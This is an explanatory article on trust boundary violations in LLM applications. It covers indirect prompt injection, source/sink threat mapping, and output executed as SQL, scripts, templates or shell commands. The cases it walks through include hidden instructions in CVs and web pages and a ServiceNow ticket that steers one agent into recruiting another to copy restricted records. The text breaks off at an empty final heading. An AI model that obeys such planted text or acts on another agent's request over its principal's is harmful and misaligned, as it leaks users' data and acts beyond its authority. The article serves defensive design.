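# Trust boundary violations in applications built on large language models

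## What a trust boundary is when a language model sits inside an application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. On its own it cannot send an email, query a database or open a file. An LLM application is the model together with the code, data stores, tools and interfaces that feed it and use its output. The surrounding code turns the model's text into actions. Examples include customer-service chatbots and coding assistants that edit files and run tests. Security problems arise when part of the application acts on the model's text, or sends data out through that text, without first making a necessary check. Security engineers have long called this kind of failure a trust boundary violation. The term applies fairly well to language models, though the way a model reads its input complicates it.

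### The parts of an LLM application

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and everything it reads for one response sits in a single sequence called the context window. Several people may have written parts of that sequence. The developer supplies a system prompt with standing instructions, such as a rule to answer only questions about billing. The user types a request. Many applications add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which code searches a document store or the web for passages that match the request and pastes them into the context window. Some also keep a memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions that code puts back into the context window.

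The simplest applications show the model's output to the user. Others offer the model tools. A tool call is output in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, for example a calendar lookup and a date. The model only writes the call. The surrounding program parses it, runs the function, and appends the result to the context window, where the model reads it before writing its next output. The program often runs the function with credentials that belong to the user or the company. An application that lets the model repeat this loop and choose each step is an agent.

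So every harmful effect passes through ordinary code, and developers can add a check there. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it. It also advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

### Trust boundaries in ordinary software

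A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that differ in trust or authority. A login form is one, since anyone can type into it and the code behind it can read customer records. The standard reference is *CWE-501* in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. It describes the boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation logic exists to let data cross the line safely.

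The entry defines the weakness as mixing trusted and untrusted data in the same data structure or structured message. Its example is a web application that copies a username from a request into the session object before checking that the user has logged in. The harm comes when other code later reads the name and treats it as verified, because the session object normally holds verified facts about the user and nothing marks this one as unverified.

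That example contains two events, the mixing of trusted and untrusted data and the later reliance on the mixed data. CWE-501 places the fault at the mixing. For LLM applications, the most useful definition places it at the later event. A trust boundary violation is then a crossing at which the receiving component relies on data, or releases it, without the check the boundary requires.

Vulnerability databases already file flaws in LLM applications under this entry. GCVE's *CWE-501 Trust Boundary Violation* lists an April 2026 advisory for OpenClaw, a locally run AI assistant that placed outside event notifications in the part of the model's input reserved for the system prompt. The senders were authenticated, but the code wrongly treated permission to report an event as permission to instruct the model. CIRCL's *CWE-501 Trust Boundary Violation* lists a 2025 flaw in how Open WebUI, a self-hosted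 chat interface, handled output from model servers run by other people. The interface treated all events from these servers as harmless, so a malicious server could run JavaScript in the user's browser, steal the login token and take over the account.

### Why the context window has no clean line through it

A developer can fix the session example by keeping unverified values in a separate object, but that fix isn't available in a context window. A document summariser has to put a stranger's document next to the developer's instructions and have one model read both. Taken literally, CWE-501 describes every LLM application that reads outside content, which makes it a poor test of whether an application is secure. The check at the receiving component therefore matters more here than the mixing of trusted and untrusted data.

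Many developers learn about this problem through an analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An insecure application builds a query by pasting the user's text into a command, and if that text contains SQL syntax, the command changes. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application supplies a command containing placeholders, which fixes the command's structure, and the database engine treats the user's text only as a value for a placeholder, whatever the text contains.

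The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against comparing prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, to SQL injection, despite their apparent similarity. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has nothing corresponding to the placeholder in a SQL query. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and both instructions and data are part of that text.

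Developers can label text by its source, because most model interfaces mark each message with a role, and model makers train their models to give some roles priority over others. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) places the application's trust boundary between privileged and untrusted input, and calls a model's adherence to that boundary when instructions conflict "instruction hierarchy enforcement". The study cites evidence that training improves this enforcement. But training only makes a behaviour more likely, whereas the database parser rules out the bad outcome. The leak rate in the study's title suggests that this difference is large.

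David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection. His argument concerns current models and seems right for them, though an architecture that kept instructions and data in separate channels would weaken it. He suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a model is "inherently confusable", so the designer's job is to limit the damage the confusion can do.

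*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes much the same position but rejects the pessimism some people draw from it. Applications can still be secured even though prompt injection has no perfect fix inside the model. The lack of such a fix means that the model should be a component inside the secured system rather than its security boundary.

### Direct and indirect injection

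In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user typing into the application, whereas in indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the model later reads on behalf of someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that only the user prompts the model, but when an application retrieves outside text, whoever wrote that text can prompt it too. They showed that when a user opened Bing Chat in the Microsoft Edge sidebar, text on the current web page could steer the chatbot even if the page hid that text from human readers. They also listed other routes for injection, such as emails to an automated assistant, code in public repositories and snippets that a user copies from a hostile website.

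David C gives a more everyday example. A recruiter's application uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides an instruction in their file. The developer assumed that a CV could only supply evidence about the candidate, but the model processes it as text like the rest of its input, so the instruction may raise the score.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters because it affects whose authority is at risk. A user who injects instructions into a chatbot with no tools and no secrets can mostly spoil only their own session. Direct injection becomes serious when the application has access to something the user lacks, such as other customers' records. Indirect injection nearly always involves such a gap, because the model acts with the victim's access while the attacker supplies only text. David C relays a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav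 Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound but severely limits what the application can do. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could no longer send mail for its owner, which may be most of what the owner wanted it for.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity concerns who may influence an action, so checking it requires tracing where the data behind the action came from. Confidentiality concerns who may learn a fact, and a check for it must examine where the data is going.

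The hidden instruction in the CV damages only integrity, since no secret gets out. If a company chatbot answers an employee's honest question from a salary file the employee has no right to open, it breaches confidentiality even though nobody has manipulated the chatbot. Many of the worst attacks damage both integrity and confidentiality. Greshake and colleagues foresaw a personal assistant that reads incoming email, has access to private data and can send messages. A stranger's email steers the assistant (integrity), and the assistant then sends the private data to the stranger (confidentiality). A designer can stop this attack either by giving the stranger's text no influence over sending messages or by keeping private data out of messages to outsiders.

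### Three kinds of violation

Executed output is model output that a downstream component interprets as code, a query, a command or active markup. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a bank's website that inserts its chatbot's reply into the page without encoding it, so the customer's browser runs a script contained in the reply. The developer assumed that the bank's own chatbot would return only text. An input filter may catch a script that an attacker submits, as in a conventional web attack, but here the model generates the script after the filter has run. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) notes that parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, are also insufficient when the model writes the structure of a query, because they protect only its values.

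Output leakage occurs when anything the model emits, including tool arguments and links, carries protected information to an unauthorised recipient. For example, an assistant might summarise a mailbox and include an image link whose web address contains a number from a private message. When the mail program automatically fetches the image, whoever runs the image server can read the number in the request. The developer wrongly assumed that a reply shown on the user's screen would go only to the user.

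A constraint is a rule, set in a prompt or in code, about what the model may output or do. A constraint violation is an output or action that breaks a constraint on which the application's security depends. For example, a shop's system prompt might forbid refunds above £50 without a manager's approval. The model writes a call for an unapproved £400 refund, and the payment code issues it because its developer assumed the prompt would enforce the limit. This is also a case of trust inheritance, in which a component accepts upstream output as authorised. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) would forbid trust inheritance at every boundary. A reply that exceeds a word limit also breaks a constraint, but the application's security doesn't usually depend on that limit.

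"Output leakage" and "constraint violation" have no standard definitions, so comparing figures requires checking what each paper counts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "Outputs Leakage" for confidential data in an agent's final response, which excludes secrets sent in a tool argument. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) counts a constraint violation when a model discloses more than its prompt allows. All eleven models in that benchmark did so, on average in 10% of the cases where a violation was possible.

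The leak rate varied widely around the average. Under the same total ban on disclosing a person's occupation, it was 0.2% when the task was to recommend productivity habits and 68.7% when the task was to describe the person's professional background. The models leaked most when they could hardly do the task without the forbidden fact, and in such conflicts only 1.6% of outputs mentioned the problem. The contradiction between task and rule was enough to cause these failures without any injected instruction.

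A breach in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* can also be output leakage if the reader had no right to the fact. The kinds of violation overlap because each corresponds to a different missing check, and one run can lack several: whether the output was safe to interpret, whether the recipient was entitled to the data, and whether anything enforced the rule. An investigator can use the trace, the ordered record of the run, to tell which checks were missing.

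### Where the OWASP list puts them

Practitioners often classify such flaws using the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 edition in August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition keeps all ten categories, changes the position of eight and renames one. The same number can therefore refer to different categories in the two editions. For example, LLM05 was Improper Output Handling in 2025 and is now Data and Model Poisoning.

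| Kind of violation | Nearest category in 2026 | In 2025 | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed output | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | The category also covers programs that automatically fetch links in model output, which is a route for leakage |
| Output leakage | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08, formerly LLM07) separately covers system prompts, tool descriptions and other context not meant for users |
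| Constraint violation | None; LLM03 Excessive Agency is closest | LLM06 | Excessive Agency concerns surplus tools, permissions and autonomy, which decide how much a broken rule can cost |

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defined the category as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it goes downstream, which makes it close to executed output. The most relevant advice for constraint violation is under Hidden Context Exposure. The shop with the refund rule used hidden context as its only control, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice that hidden context should not be the sole control for authorisation or for enforcing policy.

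The table omits prompt injection, which OWASP still lists as LLM01, because it is a cause that can lead to any of the three kinds. Each kind can also happen without an attacker. OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than usual. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

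The ranking deserves some caution. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, explains that a vote of practitioners carried three-quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, carried the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against it, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. The low count could also occur if databases tended to file an injection under its result, such as a leak or a script that ran, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened its scope, which Invicti attributes to other risks on the list becoming more urgent.

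OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools, memory and downstream effects. The refund assistant, which reads requests and moves money, falls under both.

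## Mapping the boundaries of an application

OWASP's categories describe flaws that turn up across many LLM applications. Finding them in a particular application means working out who can put text into it and what that text can end up causing. Two terms help here. A source is any input whose content someone outside the application's control may have written. A sink is any operation that can cause a security-relevant effect, such as sending, executing, writing or rendering. The procedure has five steps:

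1. List the components, with a separate entry for each model call, and note whose credentials each one uses.
2. For each input, write down everyone who could have written it.
3. For each output, write down the worst it can cause and who can receive data through it.
4. Draw the flows between components, including those that loop back.
5. List every pair of a source and a sink. Decide whether the product needs the pair and what check it requires.

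The fifth step produces what David Brauchler calls a source/sink matrix in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*. Brauchler, who leads the AI security practice at the consultancy NCC Group, presented the method at the Black Hat conference in 2025. He uses the matrix to look for cases where an attacker controls a source whose data flows to a sink they want to reach. He also suggests a blunter exercise, imagining every model in the application replaced with an attacker and asking what that attacker could do.

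### A support desk with four sources and five sinks

Suppose an online furniture shop offers its signed-in customers a support assistant. The assistant answers questions about orders, reads receipts and photos customers upload, looks up parcels on couriers' websites, emails customers a summary, and keeps notes for their next visit. The components are the chat page, the program that runs the model and its tools, the model itself, a text extractor for attachments, the order database, the mail service, a web fetcher and the memory store. The program queries the database through an account that can read every customer's orders.

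The customer message is the easiest source to rate, since the customer writes it. But customers also paste in text that other people wrote. The shop has decided to treat pasted text as the customer's own, and the map should record that decision as an accepted risk. The person who uploads an attachment, such as a receipt, may have got it from a stranger. A web page may contain text from anyone who can edit it or comment on it.

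Stored memory is a source because the model wrote each note after reading messages, attachments and web pages, and whoever wrote those may have influenced the note. It is easy to overlook because the assistant wrote the notes itself. The database would be a fifth source if its records included text typed by customers, such as delivery instructions, but the shop's query returns only order numbers, dates, prices, status codes and tracking numbers.

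| Sink | Worst effect | Who can receive data through it |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered reply | The customer's browser runs a script or loads an image from an attacker's server | The customer, and whoever runs a server named in the reply |
| Database query | The program reads another customer's orders | The model, and then anyone its output reaches |
| Email | A stranger receives private data from the shop's own address | Anyone with an email address |
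| Web request | The shop's server contacts an address that an attacker chose | Whoever runs the server at that address |
| Memory write | A planted instruction steers later conversations | Later model calls that load the note |

The drawing for step four has two loops. A web request returns a web page, and a memory write becomes stored memory in a later conversation. In the simplest version of this assistant, all text enters the context window of a single model, so text from any source can influence any sink. All 20 source-sink pairs therefore exist, including any the shop doesn't want.

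### How far to trust a model call

The shop needs a rating for the model in the middle to fill in the pairs. A safe rule, which extends the one David C relayed, is to treat each model call as no more trusted than its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret input.

The context window doesn't separate instructions from data, so one sentence on a tracking page can affect any part of the output, including the recipient of an email that the customer did ask for. The output doesn't record which input caused which words, so the mail service can't accept only the parts of a tool call that came from the customer and reject those that came from the web page.

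Developers can trust a model no more than the least trusted input it receives. Brauchler treats the two levels of trust as equal, but models also make mistakes when every input is honest, as the disclosure failures in PDC-Bench showed.

The second half of the rule covers confidentiality. A model can copy, paraphrase, translate or encode anything it has read, so searching the output for the original wording will miss some of those versions. Once a call has read a customer's order, any output of that call might contain the order. Some defences attach both ratings to data as labels that stay with it while the application runs, but a map on paper can use them too.

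The rule is pessimistic because models resist many injections, but an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. Processing the text doesn't improve its rating. Brauchler points out that attacker-controlled input stays attacker-controlled after a program converts it to a structured format such as JSON, and that it also affects any "watchdog" model that reads it to look for attacks.

Keeping the text out of the call does improve the rating. In one of Brauchler's examples, a shopping assistant uses two models. One reads customer reviews of raincoats and passes only a product identifier to the other, which can make purchases but never sees the reviews. A fake review can still influence which coat the first model recommends. Step one lists the two calls separately because they deserve different ratings.

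### The 20 pairs

Each cell below shows whether the product needs text from that source to influence that sink and, if so, what the program must check.

| Source | Rendered reply | Database query | Email | Web request | Memory write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | Needed; check markup and links | Needed; check whose orders | Needed; check recipient | Needed; check address | Needed; no check on content |
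| Attachment | Needed; check markup and links | Needed; check whose orders | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Web page | Needed; check markup and links | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Stored memory | Needed; check markup and links | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed; no check on content |

The shop needs ten of the pairs, and eight of those need a check. For database queries, the program itself adds the signed-in customer's account number, so an order number in a message or on a receipt can't open someone else's order. It takes the email's recipient from the same account. For web requests, it builds the address from the order's tracking number and a fixed list of couriers, so the model decides only whether to make the request. Before showing a reply, it encodes any markup and removes links and images that point to unknown servers. These checks protect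 confidentiality as well as integrity, because they limit where a call that has read an order can send the order's contents.

The two memory writes the application needs require no content check because customers can influence only their own later conversations. This holds only if the program, not the model, chooses which account the note belongs to, and the shop closes the pairs that lead from attachments and web pages into memory. If those pairs stay open, stored memory and every later call that loads it are no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy page the assistant has read.

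The ten unneeded pairs are harder to close than they look in the table. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is and then asks for the answer by email. The customer's request has to reach the email sink, but the tracking page is still in the context window and must not influence the message. The program could write the email from a template with database fields, or with a fresh model call that has not read the page, but either way the email would omit the courier's explanation for a delay. If the shop wants to include the explanation, it can show the customer the finished text and ask for approval. The unneeded pair then becomes a needed one with a check, and the shop should update the table.

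### Trust inheritance

A missing check is especially easy to overlook when the same company owns both sides of the boundary. In the support desk, the shop's own text extractor processes a stranger's receipt before the model reads it. If the program then files the extracted text as internal data, it gives the stranger's words more trust than they had as an uploaded file. This fault, called trust inheritance, also let the £400 refund through.

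*Unvalidated Trust*, by the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz, treats trust inheritance as a weakness that recurs across many kinds of attack. Schwarz proposes a test that works well on the drawing from step four: data should not gain privileges at any arrow merely because an upstream component labelled it as trusted.

He describes 41 failure patterns and sorts them into seven classes by mechanism, such as disguised instructions and rules that persist through a conversation. In August and September 2025 he tested most of the patterns, mainly on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp. He generally ran 100 trials per model in experiments with a single exchange and 50 in those with several, always with default settings and a new session for each trial.

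Schwarz scored the replies on five measures. Decode success means the model worked out a hidden or disguised request. Interpretation escalation means it then produced code or a concrete plan for something sensitive. Policy override means it in effect gave itself permission to proceed. In most experiments he recorded an override automatically whenever escalation occurred, so this measure adds little information. Policy deviation covers lesser inconsistencies in safety behaviour, and the fifth measure is refusal or safe redirection.

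In an experiment directly relevant to trust inheritance, Schwarz asked each model to correct a text in which scattered characters spelled out an instruction to write a program that records keystrokes. The experiment tested the assumption that a model treats anything it finds while proofreading as text to correct, not as a new request.

| Model (100 trials each) | Recovered the instruction | Produced code for it | Refused or redirected |
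|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 99% | 26% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 3% | 90% |

All three models nearly always found the instruction, but GPT-4o clearly acted on it less often than the other two. The 95% confidence intervals for producing code are roughly 18–35% for DeepSeek, 21–39% for Gemini and 1–9% for GPT-4o, so DeepSeek and Gemini are too close to rank.

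The framing of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate experiment, Schwarz asked models to decode a sentence. When the prompt looked like a riddle, DeepSeek went beyond decoding in 35% of trials, Gemini in 8% and GPT-4o in 24%. When the prompt presented the same sentence as a code-analysis task, none of the three did so in 300 trials.

I would put little weight on these figures as evidence about real applications.

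The tests used text only, with no tools attached, so the same model recovered the instruction and acted on it, and no second component could inherit trust. Schwarz did not test nine of the 41 patterns, including "Unverified Trust Propagation", his name for trust inheritance, and the pattern in which an attacker takes over an agent's planning. The classification is one author's work, and newer models have superseded the ones he used. His proposed defence, Countermind, is a blueprint that he had not yet evaluated.

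The concept does not depend on the figures. A reviewer can read a mail service's code to establish whether it checks who asked for an email. Without that check, the service will send every email the model requests.

### When one agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells cloud software that companies use to run support desks, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to that software. In 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for such software, found that one of these agents could draw others into an attack. He used two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records.

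Costello set up a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with visible instructions in its description field. When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions. The first agent could not update records, so the system found the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents out of the system.

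The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so the access controls allowed every step. Two assumptions failed: that a ticket's description only describes a problem, and that a request from another agent reflects what the administrator wants.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself show which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. That check alone would not have exposed the attack in this case, because the agents were acting for the administrator. The second agent's code also needed to check whose text had led to the request.

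A map of the first agent alone would have shown an untrusted source and no way to change a record. Three default settings connected that agent to one that could change records, without anyone building a workflow to link them. The underlying model supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and every published agent was discoverable. Step four should therefore include every connection that the configuration permits, even if no developer planned to use it.

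AppOmni reports that ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company replied that the system was operating "as designed", emailed customers about the risk, and left the feature on by default. In a report by The Hacker News (2025), Costello also called it expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. He still thinks customers should have to opt in. ServiceNow's reply doesn't settle whether the behaviour is safe, since a system can work as designed and still violate a trust boundary if the design leaves out a check.

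AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding because in November 2025 it announced a product that blocks prompt injection against ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). ServiceNow's confirmation still makes the basic behaviour credible. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

Costello's main recommendations change the map in two ways. Dividing agents into teams by task removes connections. Requiring a user to approve each action by a tool that changes records or sends email adds a check at the sink. Costello notes that the attack works only when tools run without this approval.

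### Two quick screens for the finished map

A large application can have hundreds of pairs, and two rules of thumb help a reviewer decide where to look first. The first comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who supplies the content can make the model fetch the private data and send it to them through the external channel. The reviewer looks on the map for any model call with a source, a secret input, and a sink that sends data out.

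The screen is good at catching data theft, including theft through tools that look harmless individually. Willison worries about users who combine tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to models, because no single vendor can then fix the combination. Even a single tool can be enough, as with GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues filed by anyone, access private code repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Willison also counts image loading and clickable links as external communication, so the furniture shop's chat window qualifies even without the email tool.

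The trifecta does not cover damage that involves no theft, such as a planted instruction that deletes records. It also does not cover leaks without an attacker, such as when the chatbot in the previous section used a salary file to answer an honest question. The ServiceNow case is borderline. The data went into a ticket inside the same system, so a reviewer who takes "externally" literally might decide that the trifecta does not apply. It is safer to treat any place the attacker can read as external.

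Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and it changes state or communicates externally (C). An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires human approval or other reliable validation. Because C includes changes of state, the rule covers both the deleted records and the copied ticket.

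Meta's examples show how an application can give up a property by restricting a feature instead of removing it. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so Meta restricts C by requiring a human to confirm each booking and preventing the assistant from visiting web addresses it constructed itself. The furniture shop's fixed list of couriers also restricts C. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

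Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of risks "deterministically". That is true only where code enforces the absence of the third property, and Meta notes that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also excludes several harms by design, including spam, an agent's own mistakes and false statements in its replies. An agent with only A and C can still harm third parties, for example by submitting forms on other people's websites.

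Both screens can fail when the reviewer applies them to too small a part of the application. ServiceNow's ticket reader had properties A and B, and its record manager had only B and C if the reviewer trusted requests from other agents. Each agent passes the Rule of Two on its own, but together they have all three properties. Memory creates the same problem across sessions. In one session, the furniture shop's assistant might read a hostile web page and save a note. In the next, it might load the note, open the customer's orders and send an email. If the reviewer counts stored memory as trusted, both sessions pass, although the web page's author has influenced the email. The reviewer can avoid this error by applying the screens to every group of connected calls on the map, including calls connected through memory.

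## Finding where model output is executed as code, queries or markup

Two of the furniture shop's sinks contain an interpreter, a program that treats some of the text it receives as instructions. The customer's browser interprets markup and scripts in the reply, and the database engine interprets SQL. Other applications pass model output to a template engine, a command shell or Python. In every such attack, the attacker's text influences the model, the model outputs a string, and an interpreter treats that string as instructions.

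The first step of an attack, prompt injection, may be easier than laboratory results suggest. Cui, Wu and Backes (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that real applications were more vulnerable to prompt injection than the ones used in research, and that simple instructions were more effective than complex ones. But *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* reports that simple injections from earlier studies no longer worked reliably on newer models. A reviewer can't know which result will apply to next year's model, so it makes sense to assume that the injection succeeds and to closely examine the last step, where ordinary code executes the model's output.

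### Why a filter on the input misses it

A SQL injection filter checks user input for SQL. In an application that uses a model to turn questions into queries, a user can request the whole user table in plain English, which contains no SQL for the filter to detect. The model then translates the request into a valid, harmful query after the filter has run.

Encoding can also hide a script from an input filter. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on DeepSeek's chat site in 2024. His prompt contained an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. The site's developers had assumed that replies were text to display, but the page rendered the reply as markup, and the browser ran the script with access to the user's login token. An input filter could stop this only by predicting everything the model might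 write.

Code scanners can miss model output that reaches a dangerous function. Many use taint analysis, which marks untrusted data and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches such a function. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that two established scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, never mark a model's return value as untrusted, so they stop tracking the data at the model call. A scanner can work out what an ordinary function does with its input by analysing the function's code, but a model has no such code to analyse and may copy the input, reword it, reduce it to a score, turn it into a command or ignore it.

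The form of the output matters as much as its content. Xu and colleagues give the example of CVE-2026-22175, a publicly disclosed vulnerability in OpenClaw. An attacker sends the assistant a message that contains a command. Nothing happens if the model only mentions the command in prose, but if it writes the command into a tool call, the program runs it and the computer's password file leaks.

The obvious fix is to mark everything a model returns as untrusted, as in the shop's map. In a scanner, this rule produces many false alarms. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it scored 47.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms. Their method, PRISM, scored 81.7% by classifying how each piece of input shows up in the output. But PRISM's labels come from prompts filled with plausible values, and an injected instruction might make a model use an input that it normally ignores.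 I'd therefore use the labels to sort a long list of warnings, but still treat all model output as untrusted when deciding whether a design is safe.

### The sinks and their missing checks

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* calls these attacks LLM2X, where X is the familiar web vulnerability that the attack ultimately exploits. That vulnerability usually already exists in a component that trusts its input too much, and the model carries the attacker's influence to it. Five of the eight variants are based on documented cases.

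| Sink | What the developer assumed | Missing check | Ordinary fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL engine | The model would write only the queries the feature needed | Whether this query may run | A fixed query with parameters |
| Browser | The reply was text to display | Whether the reply contains active markup | Output encoding, or removal of all markup outside a short permitted list |
| Template engine | The reply was content, not a template | Whether the engine will evaluate the reply | A fixed template that receives the reply as a value |
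| Shell or tool server | The argument described one harmless command | Whether the argument contains a second command | Separate arguments with no shell, and a list of permitted commands |
| Object lookup | Anyone who asked about an order could see it | Whether the requester owns the object | A search limited to the requester's own objects |

The SQL case comes from early work on "prompt-to-SQL" injection. LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, asked the model to complete a template, extracted the SQL from its answer and ran it. The database account could access every table and run any kind of statement. Putting rules against destructive statements in the prompt did not protect the database, because an injection could override them. In an indirect version of the attack, an attacker saved a misleading record in a jobs database, and the chatbot then told other users that there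 were no vacancies. This worked without harmful SQL because the application treated its query results as facts.

When a product needs the model to write SQL, query parameters can't protect the query's structure. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* recommends a read-only account, a list of permitted tables, and a parser that rejects forbidden operations.

For the browser, output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that display the same characters, so the reader sees the script as text. The right encoding depends on where the reply goes, since different characters are special inside an attribute, a script or a web address. The developer must also apply it every time the application displays the reply. If the shop saves a conversation as a support ticket and a staff page shows it without encoding, the script runs with the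 staff member's session. Encoding and markup filtering stop scripts, but a permitted link or image can still carry data out.

A template engine builds pages or messages by evaluating expressions inside a template. In one documented case, an agent framework passed the model's reply to the Jinja2 engine as the template, so the engine evaluated any expression in the reply, including ones that could run commands on the server. The fix is for the developer to write the template and the engine to insert the reply as a value without evaluating it, much like a parameterised query.

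The shell case involves aws-mcp-server, a server for MCP, the standard for connecting tools to models. It gave coding assistants a tool for running Amazon's cloud commands, and it passed on the model's argument in a way that let a second command follow the first (CVE-2025-5277). An outsider often can't reach such a server directly, because it runs on the developer's own machine, but Snyk Labs showed that text planted in a code repository could reach it through the assistant. The developer makes a harmless request about storage, and the model appends the attacker's command to the tool call. If the server runs the command without a shell, the operating system passes the arguments to one program, and the characters that separate commands lose their special meaning. The program's own options may still be dangerous, so the table also calls for a list of permitted commands.

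The object lookup happened in a shop's public chatbot, which extracted an order number from the conversation and returned the matching record without checking who was asking. Order numbers were predictable and nothing limited the number of requests, so an outsider could collect other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. In *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps*, Sen and Liu (2026) propose finding such leaks automatically by analysing the code for places where different users' data overlap. However, they present the approach as a basis for testing and list open problems, including how to handle the model as a black box.

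The remaining three LLM2X variants are scenarios that the authors constructed by analogy:

- In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request that writes to an assistant's memory. The server assumes that the user meant to send it. The fix is to verify the request's origin and require an unpredictable token.
- In an XML external entity attack, the model writes an XML document that tells the parser to fetch a file. Turning off that parser feature removes the problem.
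- In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the application's server contacts an address that the attacker chose. The program should build the address itself from a validated identifier, as the furniture shop does with tracking numbers.

"Constructed" describes the paper's examples and doesn't mean the flaws are hypothetical. The paper includes a test of SSRF in an application built for the purpose, and the vulnerability counts below include real instances of it.

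### The confused deputy

The order lookup differs from the other cases in the group because nothing executes the order number. The database handles it as a plain value, so parameterising the query would not have helped. The problem was that the chatbot's lookup code could read the whole order table and used that access for anyone who asked, including an outsider who had no access to the table.

This is the confused deputy problem that David C raised about models in general. A privileged component uses its privileges for someone who lacks them. Nobody has to steal a password, and the database receives a valid query from a valid account.

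*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* applies the term only to some applications with tools. In the DeepSeek attack, the model had no special access. It wrote a script, and the victim's browser supplied the login token. The distinction helps a reviewer know which fix to look for. If the model only passes a string to an interpreter, the program has to stop the interpreter from treating the string as instructions. If a tool has more authority than the requester, even a well-formed call can do the damage, so the tool has to check the requester's rights.

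Some tools need both fixes. Removing the shell from aws-mcp-server would block the extra command, but planted text could still make the assistant run a permitted command with the developer's cloud credentials. Checking the developer's rights wouldn't prevent this, because the developer is allowed to run the command. As with ServiceNow's agents, nothing identifies whose text led to the call. The usual fallback is to require the developer to approve any command that changes something.

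### How often it happens

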